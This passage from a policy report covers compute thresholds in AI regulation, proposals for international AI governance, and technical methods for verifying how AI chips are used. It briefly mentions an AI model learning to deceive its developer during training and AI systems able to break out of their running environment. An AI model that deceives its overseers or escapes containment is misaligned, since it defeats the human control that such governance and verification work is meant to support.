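|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Report training, security and test results | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Evaluate and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Law, with these duties still to apply |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million; lower figures for fine-tuning | Safety plans, reasonable care, ability to shut down | Vetoed |

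Chinese scholars also published a draft AI law in March 2024 with a category for foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The draft was only an academic proposal and gave no numerical threshold.

### Why regulators use a number known before training

Regulators care about what a model can do, so a rule based on capabilities would be more direct. The trouble is timing. Belfield points out that developers often discover capabilities only after training, or even after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the chips it has reserved, or from the design. For a standard language model that uses all its weights at every step, a common rule of thumb is:

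training FLOP ≈ 6 x number of weights x number of tokens

Caputo gives 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text, as typical of leading models in early 2025. A model trained on that many tokens reaches 10^26 FLOP if it has about 1.1 trillion weights. The developer knows the number of tokens and weights before training starts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, give another argument against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Under a compute threshold, it can't avoid regulation by not looking.

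A threshold also exempts small developers. Pistillo and colleagues regard training compute as a filter that selects models for closer study, and accept that it does not measure how dangerous a model is. On that view, a false alarm is a fairly minor problem, because the regulator examines the model and finds little to worry about. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and several developments since 2023 have made that more likely.

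### How training compute and capability drift apart

Better algorithms are the most general problem, since a fixed threshold gradually stops covering a capability that takes less and less calculation to train. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the amount needed falls by a constant factor r each year. After t years it takes 10^26 ÷ r^t. The rate is uncertain, and even a modest disagreement about it grows quickly:

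| Years later | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 x 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 x 10^23 FLOP |

If the training compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that first required a run at the American threshold would need less than the European threshold after about 25 months. If it fell sixfold each year, this would take about 15 months. A regulator who assumed the slower rate when the faster one was correct would, after two years, be watching for runs four times larger than the capability required.

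Post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial pass through its data, is easier to deal with because a legal definition can include it, as the Commerce Department's proposal did. When lawmakers first discussed thresholds, post-training was usually thought to take about 1% of training compute. By mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, as developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

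A training threshold does not count inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It performed much better than other leading models in mathematics and coding, and better still with more time to think. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in those fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

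Caputo went further and argued that returns from ever larger initial training runs might be running out, partly for lack of good data, and that laws based on scale were therefore losing their justification. Developers have since gone on to larger runs, so his claim has not held up well as a prediction about compute. Training compute still identifies most of the companies at the frontier, but it has become a poor way to rank their models, as the case of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 showed.

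Small developers can also get around a threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the larger one's training. Anderljung and colleagues describe an early case from March 2023, when Stanford researchers used sample answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune LLaMA for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, did not match the OpenAI model. A FLOP count for such a model would omit most of the computation behind its abilities unless the law also counted the larger model's training compute, which an outside developer may not know.

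How to count training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute lost when a run fails and restarts. If a model keeps learning after its release, training may never end. Companies close to a threshold would have an incentive to choose the counting method that keeps them under it, and regulators would then have to audit them.

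These definitions matter even more between countries. The American order counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the European threshold counts only floating-point operations. Two governments could both adopt a threshold of 10^26 operations and still disagree about whether a particular training run had crossed it. Governments that hope to match their rules later would find it easier if they agreed on how to count operations before choosing a threshold.

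### Moving the threshold or regulating the company

The obvious response to these objections is to update the threshold. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to do so regularly. *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, also provides for adjusting the Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with capability tests.

The reasons for updating the threshold conflict. Belfield wants it to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a threshold that began at 10^26 would have to reach 2.5 x 10^27 after two years. A threshold meant to keep covering the same capability would have to fall to 1.1 x 10^25 over the same period, even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. The two numbers differ by a factor of more than 200.

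Some risks call for lowering the compute threshold over time and others for raising it, so a single threshold can't address both. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon remains dangerous when better models exist, so the threshold for that risk should fall. A rising threshold makes more sense for risks that come from being the first to reach an unfamiliar capability, and it keeps the regulator's workload manageable.

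Lawmakers can also combine triggers, and coverage depends on whether they join them with "and" or "or". SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million, so models would have dropped out of coverage as computing grew cheaper. In the worked example, a 10^26 run takes about 69 million chip-hours, so it would fall outside the bill once an hour on an H100 cost less than about $1.44. European law uses "or", since the Commission can also designate a capable model below 10^25 FLOP. The American order also widened coverage by setting a lower threshold for biological models, which partly addressed Newsom's later complaint about small, specialised systems.

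Basing rules on how companies use AI, as Newsom preferred, also has problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions about consumers. Read literally, it might have applied to a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A rule on uses would also do little about a model that learns to deceive its developer during training.

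They propose regulating large developers as companies instead. Their sample text, published by the Carnegie Endowment, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation, where a bank's rules depend partly on its size because a failure in one part can endanger the rest and because its products change quickly, whereas a drug changes little after it is made. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

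This would avoid many arguments over FLOP. A covered company would have duties for o1-mini as well as o1, and a regulator could look at risks that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a spy stealing an important algorithm. A spending threshold should also need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

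But spending is still a proxy, and a rule based on it would miss a dangerous model from a developer that spends little, just as SB 1047 would have. It also fits less well with a later international agreement, because a government can demand accounts from companies at home, but a rival government would have trouble checking them, especially if the developer belonged to a conglomerate or a state. Foreign inspectors could at least count the developer's chips. A country could use spending to decide which companies to regulate and still require those companies to record their compute, so that it could show the records to other governments later.

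## Plans for turning national rules into an international system, 2023 to 2025

While governments were writing the first compute thresholds, researchers and campaigners were planning how national rules could grow into an international system. Some plans would have an international body inspect how each country regulates its developers, while others would have it inspect the developers' data centres. The plans also differ on whether China would take part. Most would encourage countries to join by making it hard for those outside the system to buy advanced AI chips.

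### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out an early detailed plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It uses jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a country's own regulation meets a standard and leaves the inspection of companies to that country. The plan has five steps:

1. Countries with leading AI industries regulate their own developers, through licences and liability for harm.
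2. Their regulators help other countries set up similar offices, by exchanging experts and sharing whatever technical information is safe to share.
3. Once governments agree on minimum standards, they create an International AI Organization (IAIO). It checks whether each country has written the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and stop selling them AI chips and other inputs.
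5. As an option, the IAIO certifies only those countries that have put these trade restrictions into their own law.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator hurts a government politically, so each government would rather leave the job to others. If every member's law already contains the restrictions, they apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to stop them. But Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

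The plan draws on how aviation, shipping and banking are regulated. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also judges for itself whether foreign governments apply those standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot open new routes there. Countries that fall short can get help. For example, after ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there to resolve a serious safety concern.

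A country must make sure that ships flying its flag meet the rules of the International Maritime Organization. Other countries can detain a substandard ship in port, even if its flag country never joined the agreement. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, assesses a country's laws and judges how well they work against 11 defined outcomes. It puts weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier.

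These methods work because an aircraft, a ship or a bank has a nationality that others can check, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model helped design an imported part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban on selling chips to uncertified countries therefore looks easier to enforce than the ban on importing their products.

As an example of a common standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country should require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The thresholds might be 10^24 FLOP for models and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. Data centre operators would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. The two thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP at the useful speed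 assumed in the earlier worked example. Both are now very low. The FLOP threshold is a tenth of the European one, and a regulator using it today would spend much of their time on models far behind the frontier.

Each country would inspect its own companies because of the risk of leaks. An inspector who knows enough to judge whether a frontier model is safe will probably learn how its developer trained it, and rival governments would want that information. Even setting a training-compute threshold can involve secrets, since the right number of FLOP depends on how efficient the best algorithms are. A government could recommend a standard without explaining it, but others would then be less likely to adopt it.

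Countries without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. To support this idea, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company. He said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not have the same credibility. His remark also counts against the main part of the plan, because the most capable developers would be in countries that inspect their own companies. The IAIO could confirm that a national regulator has a legal mandate and competent staff, but it would have more difficulty detecting that the regulator had been lenient with a company its government wanted to win.

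The plan also leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect slower progress. They hope civilian rules will be a testing ground for military ones. Until military rules exist, a government could exempt a frontier project by putting it under the defence ministry.

### Offering chips and other benefits to countries that regulate

In *Chips for Peace*, a title that recalls Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, O'Keefe (2024) bases his plan on the chip supply. The United States and its democratic allies would go first, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. They would regulate frontier AI at home and formalise the export controls they already coordinate. They would then negotiate common standards and admit most other countries willing to accept all the terms.

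That package has three commitments. Members would hold frontier AI developed or deployed on their territory to common safety standards, regulators would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find likely frontier developers, and the models would be tested for dangerous capabilities. Each country could decide how to treat models without such capabilities.

Members that gain most from AI would also share the benefits, especially with poorer members. This could mean cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to have the main say in what would make the offer attractive, partly because China may offer technology on easier terms.

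Finally, to stop outsiders from undermining the agreement, members would require developers to protect model weights from theft. They would also restrict exports of chips, and perhaps access to cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. A central body's experts could inspect members, and members could assess one another, as FATF members do. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

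The benefits give countries a better reason to join than the threat of a chip ban alone. But as O'Keefe warns, a government that has received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Members could more easily withdraw access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre, but that arrangement would make the recipient more dependent on the countries that own the chips.

O'Keefe says the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may be tempted to regulate a national champion leniently, or to build frontier systems themselves. He also says nobody yet knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost.

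### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's plan is the most detailed. It describes national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips and a joint project to build frontier AI, and divides each into phases.

National regulation would extend the duties that governments were introducing when he wrote in September 2024:

1. Developers already had to notify the American government of large training runs. They would next have to assess the risks before starting, perhaps in a "safety case" like those for nuclear power plants. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators do for rocket launches.
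2. Developers would have to meet set standards of security instead of just describing what they do. Belfield uses a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. He says that no company had reached the third.
3. Large data centres would send auditors anonymous reports on how customers use their chips. Inspectors might later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.
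4. Independent testers would examine models during and after training, and a regulator could refuse to allow a release until the developer had done more tests or added safeguards.

A developer that refused to comply could not accumulate many advanced chips. Governments could withhold chips in this way without any foreign agreement, as long as they controlled domestic sales. But the first phase depended on a reporting requirement that President Trump revoked four months after the paper's date.

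The second institution would be an International AI Agency, the "IAEA for AI". Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would first test the next generation of frontier models and share the results. They would then agree on common methods of testing for each danger, which would in effect be standards. In the third phase, governments would use international AI summits to agree on safeguards, such as the level of risk at which a developer must tighten its security.

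In the fourth phase, the agency would begin light monitoring by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. Later it could use remote methods to verify facts about a computation without revealing its content. In the fifth phase, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and help countries to benefit from the technology.

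Belfield says his proposed agency would differ from the IAIO in degree. The IAIO would certify governments, while his agency would monitor companies and computing clusters, and might inspect them itself. A separate agreement would also back up his agency, as the NPT backs up the IAEA.

Under this Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's safeguards. The first phase would be a registry that records each chip from factory to disposal. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, though these would miss Huawei's chips. In the second phase, sellers would record who is responsible for each chip, and auditors would make random checks. In the third, manufacturers would build in functions that confirm a chip's location, limit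 how many chips a user can link together, or shut a chip down if it loses its authorisation.

Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the fourth phase. The suppliers can't reward compliance until the agency can tell them who complies, so governments would need other reasons to accept the early stages of monitoring. Belfield's reasons are that governments worry about unsafe AI abroad and don't want a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their industries. Those motives may be enough for close allies, but a country that hopes to attract data centres with looser rules would have little reason to join until the suppliers could credibly threaten to cut it off.

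The agreement would leave most of the chip trade alone. Belfield estimates that advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 chips overall.

Belfield's fourth institution is a project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together. He calculated that if costs kept rising, a training run in 2030 might take 2 x 10^29 FLOP, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He sees the F-35 fighter programme as a closer model than the CERN physics laboratory, because frontier AI has military uses and the members would not want to share it with rivals. The F-35's partner countries get different levels of access depending on how much they pay. The programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

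The partners would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, then train a single frontier model. If that went well, they would invest more with each generation. In the fourth phase they would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips first, or only, to the joint project, and other developers would get them once the project had moved on to better ones, so governments would not need to ban anyone else from training frontier models. The fifth phase would be an agreement with adversaries, who could monitor one large project more easily than many small ones.

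Belfield compares this project with leaving frontier AI to companies or to a single government. He ranks it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. The project would concentrate power, since perhaps four frontier developers would become one. He expects the American government to make the final decisions, while allies could object or leave. An ally that depended on the project for frontier AI might find it hard to leave.

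### Starting with a halt to the most dangerous development

The campaign group ControlAI wants national rules to do much more from the start. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) treats superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more powerful than humans, as a threat to human survival. In the first phase, "Safety", countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building it for 20 years. In the second, "Stability", international institutions would prevent rivalry between states from making those controls collapse. In the third, "Flourishing", scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

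The national laws would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environment they run in. Developers would need licences for models above a certain size. Regulators could halt training runs, withdraw licences and dissolve companies.

The plan's steps are staged, but one country's ban does not bind developers elsewhere. The 20-year halt would therefore depend on every leading country acting at about the same time, before international institutions exist to reassure them about one another. In practice, this makes the plan close to the treaty-first approach.

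The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes making the first national step conditional on other countries' cooperation. In its example, the American government would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips. The government would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. It would introduce domestic oversight and licensing within about a year.

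If other countries don't follow, the United States loses less from a conditional pause than from an unconditional one. A conditional pause also gives them a reason to follow, because the pause would otherwise end. But that threat works only on a government that fears an unrestricted American industry more than it wants to catch up with it. A rival might prefer to keep training while the Americans waited.

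A red-team critique, which looks for ways a plan could fail, tested *A Narrow Path* against Chinese politics. The plan relies on regulators who are independent of politicians, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from national ministries, local governments and favoured companies. Local officials have reason to protect an AI company that brings investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. Enforcement improved after the central government sent in its own inspectors.

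Companies could also evade the licences, for example by training several models below the threshold and merging them afterwards. And China might comply while it needs foreign chips but lose interest once it can make its own.

The critique suggests judging Chinese regulators by their competence and by whether outsiders can verify their work, without requiring them to be independent. Its model is China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators sit within Party-led ministries and the IAEA still carries out inspections. It also calls for rewards and penalties from the start, and says the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle. The critique's objection also applies to jurisdictional certification, which depends just as heavily on national regulators doing their job.

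The table sets the four main plans side by side.

| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First national step | Licences and liability | Safety standards for frontier AI | Risk assessment before large training runs | Bans and licences meant to prevent superintelligence |
| What leads to the next step | Agreement on minimum standards | Allies formalise their cooperation on chip exports | Governments and companies want matching rules | National controls need protection from rivalry |
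| Who inspects | National regulators inspect companies; the IAIO assesses countries | National regulators, checked by a central body and other members | National auditors, later the international agency | National regulators, later an international system |
| Reward for countries | Trade in chips and AI products | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | The newest chips; for allies, a place in the joint project | Protection from uncontrolled AI |
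| Penalty | Loss of markets and chip supplies | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | No new advanced chips | Companies lose licences or face closure |
| China's place | Could regulate itself and seek certification | Left open | Probably outside, with a later agreement | Has to take part for the halt to work |

None of the plans gives a measurable trigger for moving from one stage to the next, such as a number of participating countries or a level of model capability. They rely on governments seeing an advantage in going further. This makes the plans adaptable, but a government could stop after the first step without breaking any promise.

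### Whether an IAEA for AI could work

The idea of an IAEA for AI became popular in mid-2023, when its supporters included OpenAI's leaders and the UN Secretary-General. Belfield answers three common criticisms of it.

Some critics argue that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons by 1957 but have no such agreement about frontier AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious particular risks are. However, governments knew what the bomb could do in 1946 and still did not reach an agreement. Tests could show whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, but they are less likely to settle how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of a rival.

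Another criticism is that inspectors can measure uranium, whereas AI is software. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for training, which depends on physical equipment. He compares a training run to uranium enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into fuel or weapons material. The comparison no longer holds after training, because a developer can give away any number of copies of a model and still have it, unlike a country that gives away enriched uranium. O'Keefe adds that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. An agency that inspected training could therefore miss a stolen model, and would have to avoid disrupting much ordinary business.

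The third objection is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield says that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations, and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Membership is a weak measure of success, since Iraq belonged throughout its secret weapons programme. The IAEA tightened its inspections afterwards, but AI regulators may not have the decades that its members had to learn.

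Trager and colleagues raise a more basic problem. IAEA inspections under the NPT check the countries without nuclear weapons, which suits all five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency would need to inspect the leading powers, which are each other's main rivals and have the most valuable secrets. Violations would also go to the UN Security Council, where politics could delay a response too long for such a fast-moving technology. Belfield's gradual approach may help protect these secrets, because inspectors could start with remote checks and a few chips, but it doesn't give a leading power a reason to admit inspectors.

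### How a supplier club looks from outside

A small group of allies can act faster than the whole world, and its members already trust one another with sensitive information. But as Trager and colleagues recognise, countries outside the group may see its standards as illegitimate and ignore them.

Belfield acknowledges the same risk. Critics have long called the NPT's divide between nuclear and non-nuclear countries unfair, and a chip agreement would create a similar one. He expects that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could begin as a modern version of COCOM, through which Western countries kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and that precedent would not ease the resentment.

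Outsiders would also have reason to question the purpose of the conditions. American policy advice in 2025 often treated control of chips as a way to stay ahead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended safeguards on data centres in the Gulf that would also keep Saudi Arabia and the Emirates from overtaking the United States in compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". A government that meets every safety standard but still can't buy enough chips to compete will probably conclude that safety was not the main purpose.

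The Carnegie Endowment also describes the limits of this leverage. If Washington controls exports too tightly, American companies lose major foreign markets. If it largely removes the controls on countries other than China, smuggling to China becomes easier. Either extreme would weaken the leverage, because the offer of chips persuades other countries only while sellers can both supply chips and withhold them.

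China is the hardest case. Belfield argues that his agreement would be less hostile than the export controls in force when he wrote, which denied China advanced chips, because it would restore access to countries that verifiably met the standards. But he also thinks the agency setting and checking those standards would probably exclude China, partly because of worries about espionage. China could regain access only if the agency later admitted it or agreed to certify non-members. The joint project would make things worse from China's point of view, since one of its stated advantages is a clear lead over any Chinese rival.

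Rivalry need not rule out an agreement. *America First Meets Safety First*, an article in AI Frontiers, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements during decades of competition for nuclear advantage. But each had its own arsenal and did not rely on the other for parts. China would be closer to that position if it could make enough of its own advanced chips, and O'Keefe thinks his plan would then be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. The suppliers have the most leverage while China still needs their chips, but Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the last institution he proposes, when China may need those chips much less.

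## Methods for checking what chips were used for, 2023 to 2026

Counting chips shows only computing capacity, so plans that rely on inspectors also need workload verification, a check on what the chips did. The check must not expose model weights, training data or algorithms, which a rival would most like to steal. Researchers have published several designs since 2023 and tested a few of them in laboratories.

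### Snapshots, training records and random checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early complete scheme. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme starts with the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. From time to time, the firmware would take a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and log a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data, so an inspector can't learn anything about the model from the log alone.

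Developers would keep a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would then:

1. choose chips at random and read their logs;
2. ask the developer which training run explains each logged snapshot, and check that the hash matches weights in the transcript;
3. pick random segments of the transcript, start from the saved weights and repeat the training steps to see whether they lead to the next saved weights;
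4. calculate from the transcript how much compute the run took and whether it broke a rule.

Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the run itself, so inspectors would repeat only a sample. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a 1% sample would take 1,000 H100s about a month. Inspectors could still detect a large fraud from a small sample. If a developer had invented a tenth of its transcript, there is about a 95% chance that 29 segments chosen at random would include at least one false one.

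The same arithmetic decides how many chips to inspect. Suppose 1% of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.99 chance of being innocent, and the chance that 300 such chips are all innocent is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The chance of finding at least one guilty chip is therefore:

1 - 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of chips in the forbidden run than on the total number of chips. The 29,000-chip run from the earlier example would occupy 1% of a stock of 2.9 million. In a stock ten times larger it would occupy 0.1%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. The formula also assumes that every chip in the run holds a log that would reveal it. If only half do, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one, and it takes about 600 to get back to 95%. Even so, the staffing looks modest, since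 Shavit's estimate was about 232 inspectors.

Sampling works only if the inspectors have a full list of chips. Shavit therefore also proposes monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

### Repeating a training run in practice

Computers rarely repeat a large training run exactly, because chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, and adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checks on training that use fewer resources, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy where developers have tuned their systems for speed. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which makes some cheating harder to detect.

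*OVIG* checks training by comparing gradients, the corrections that training calculates for the weights. Honest runs vary, so it measures how much they vary to set the permitted difference. It checks only selected points to save effort. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a calculation was correct without anyone repeating it, but such proofs still take too much computation for routine training of large models.

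*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a commercial version of replay for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune or run a model. The provider divides the work into blocks and records hashes at the boundaries. The customer then repeats some blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides code and data from the machine's owner. Each block can be checked separately, so many machines can share the checking. The main concern is a provider that cuts corners, but a government with its own chip industry would be a much more capable opponent.

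*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what is feasible, still rates checks on training transcripts as needing research and development.

### Accounting for the chips' time

MIRI's summary of verification methods condenses a much longer study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The study examines how governments could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that tests of a model are genuine. It assumes strong political support for an agreement and well-resourced states that try to cheat.

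To meet the second goal, a data centre could keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would verify enough of the register to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of that time, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained. The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million, so a cheating operator would need about 19 months to accumulate enough unexplained time. Ten such data centres working together would need about two months. A margin of error that is acceptable for one site may therefore be too large for a whole country.

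Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, such as 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. A chatbot's answers are short texts, while chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients for all its weights. Suppose the group produces 100,000 tokens a second and each takes 200 bytes to send, including the packaging around it. A link just fast enough for this carries 20 megabytes a second. The gradients of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 28 hours to cross that link once, and training requires many such exchanges. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but not the code. The limit would be less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

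Another option is to make chips that can run models but not train them. MIRI notes that companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but a determined state might manage to train models on them, so the designers would have to deliberately prevent that.

For the third goal, both governments could approve the testing software in advance and run it in a trusted execution environment. They would also have to confirm that the model under test was the one the developer had trained or released. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to keep out a capable state.

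They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if verification had to start very soon, although most of the methods they review need years of research. This is because physical access can often replace technology. Inspectors who are allowed to enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras can begin almost at once. If a government refuses to admit them, verification would have to wait for devices that can collect the same information from a distance.

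### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions. Did the operator do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did its known data centres do anything else? Does it have other chips it has not declared? They propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers, and each could in principle help answer all four.

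| Layer | What it relies on | What inspectors could learn | Protection for secrets | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Approved firmware and signed records of work | Which code, data and model a chip used | Tests run on encrypted data and release only the result | On sale in basic forms, but probably possible to hack |
| Network taps | Devices that log samples of data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Vetted devices; analysis on trusted computers | Mostly designs; the strongest need new network hardware |
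| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, combined with partial replay | Whether declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' activity | Sensors record no code or data; replay happens in a trusted cluster | Needs new protocols and equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report violations | Anything the staff know | Private reports on agreed subjects | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
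| Interviews | The difficulty of keeping a shared lie consistent | Contradictions and admissions | Agreed limits on questions | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Potentially anything | None by agreement | Already in use; hard for other countries to check |

Security features inside the chip give the most complete view. They rely on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unapproved firmware. The firmware could then sign a certificate stating which data and code produced a model. But the inspector has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and these features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in products of this kind from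 Intel and AMD. Makers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware after selling the chip. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Devices outside the chip avoid much of this problem because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing equipment. These devices are less precise, however, because inspectors must infer the chip's activity from its power use or traffic. An accurate system might need one sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

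Replay and sensors complement each other. Replay can confirm that a declared training run is genuine, but it can't detect a run that the operator leaves out. Sensors can show that the chips did more work than the operator declared, though they don't prove what the declared work was.

Human sources can also help, because a state that tampers with its chips needs engineers who know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government could still confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, and AI systems that take over more of the engineering would make this easier.

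Multiple layers of verification reinforce each other only if they check for the same kind of violation. If three independent layers each catch half of all false declarations, together they catch seven out of eight. But if a system catches 99% of false declarations and only 30% of undeclared clusters, violators will mostly use undeclared clusters. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part.

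All the technical layers also need a safe place to examine secret material. This could be a trusted cluster, where the inspectors would supply and secure the computers and the inspected side would control everything that left the building. The tests might release only the word "pass" or "fail". Fixed software could run them, but a human auditor would be better at following up odd results, though the auditor would also learn more of the secret material. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since operators could erase an AI's memory afterwards.

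Research funding has been small compared with the task. By one count, grants for one leading approach totaled $4.1 million in 2024, and funding for related chip mechanisms was expected to be $2 million to $10 million in 2025.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The approach that received the $4.1 million, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts a separate secure processor next to each AI chip. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both, and in some versions it destroys the chip if someone tries to break in. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to.

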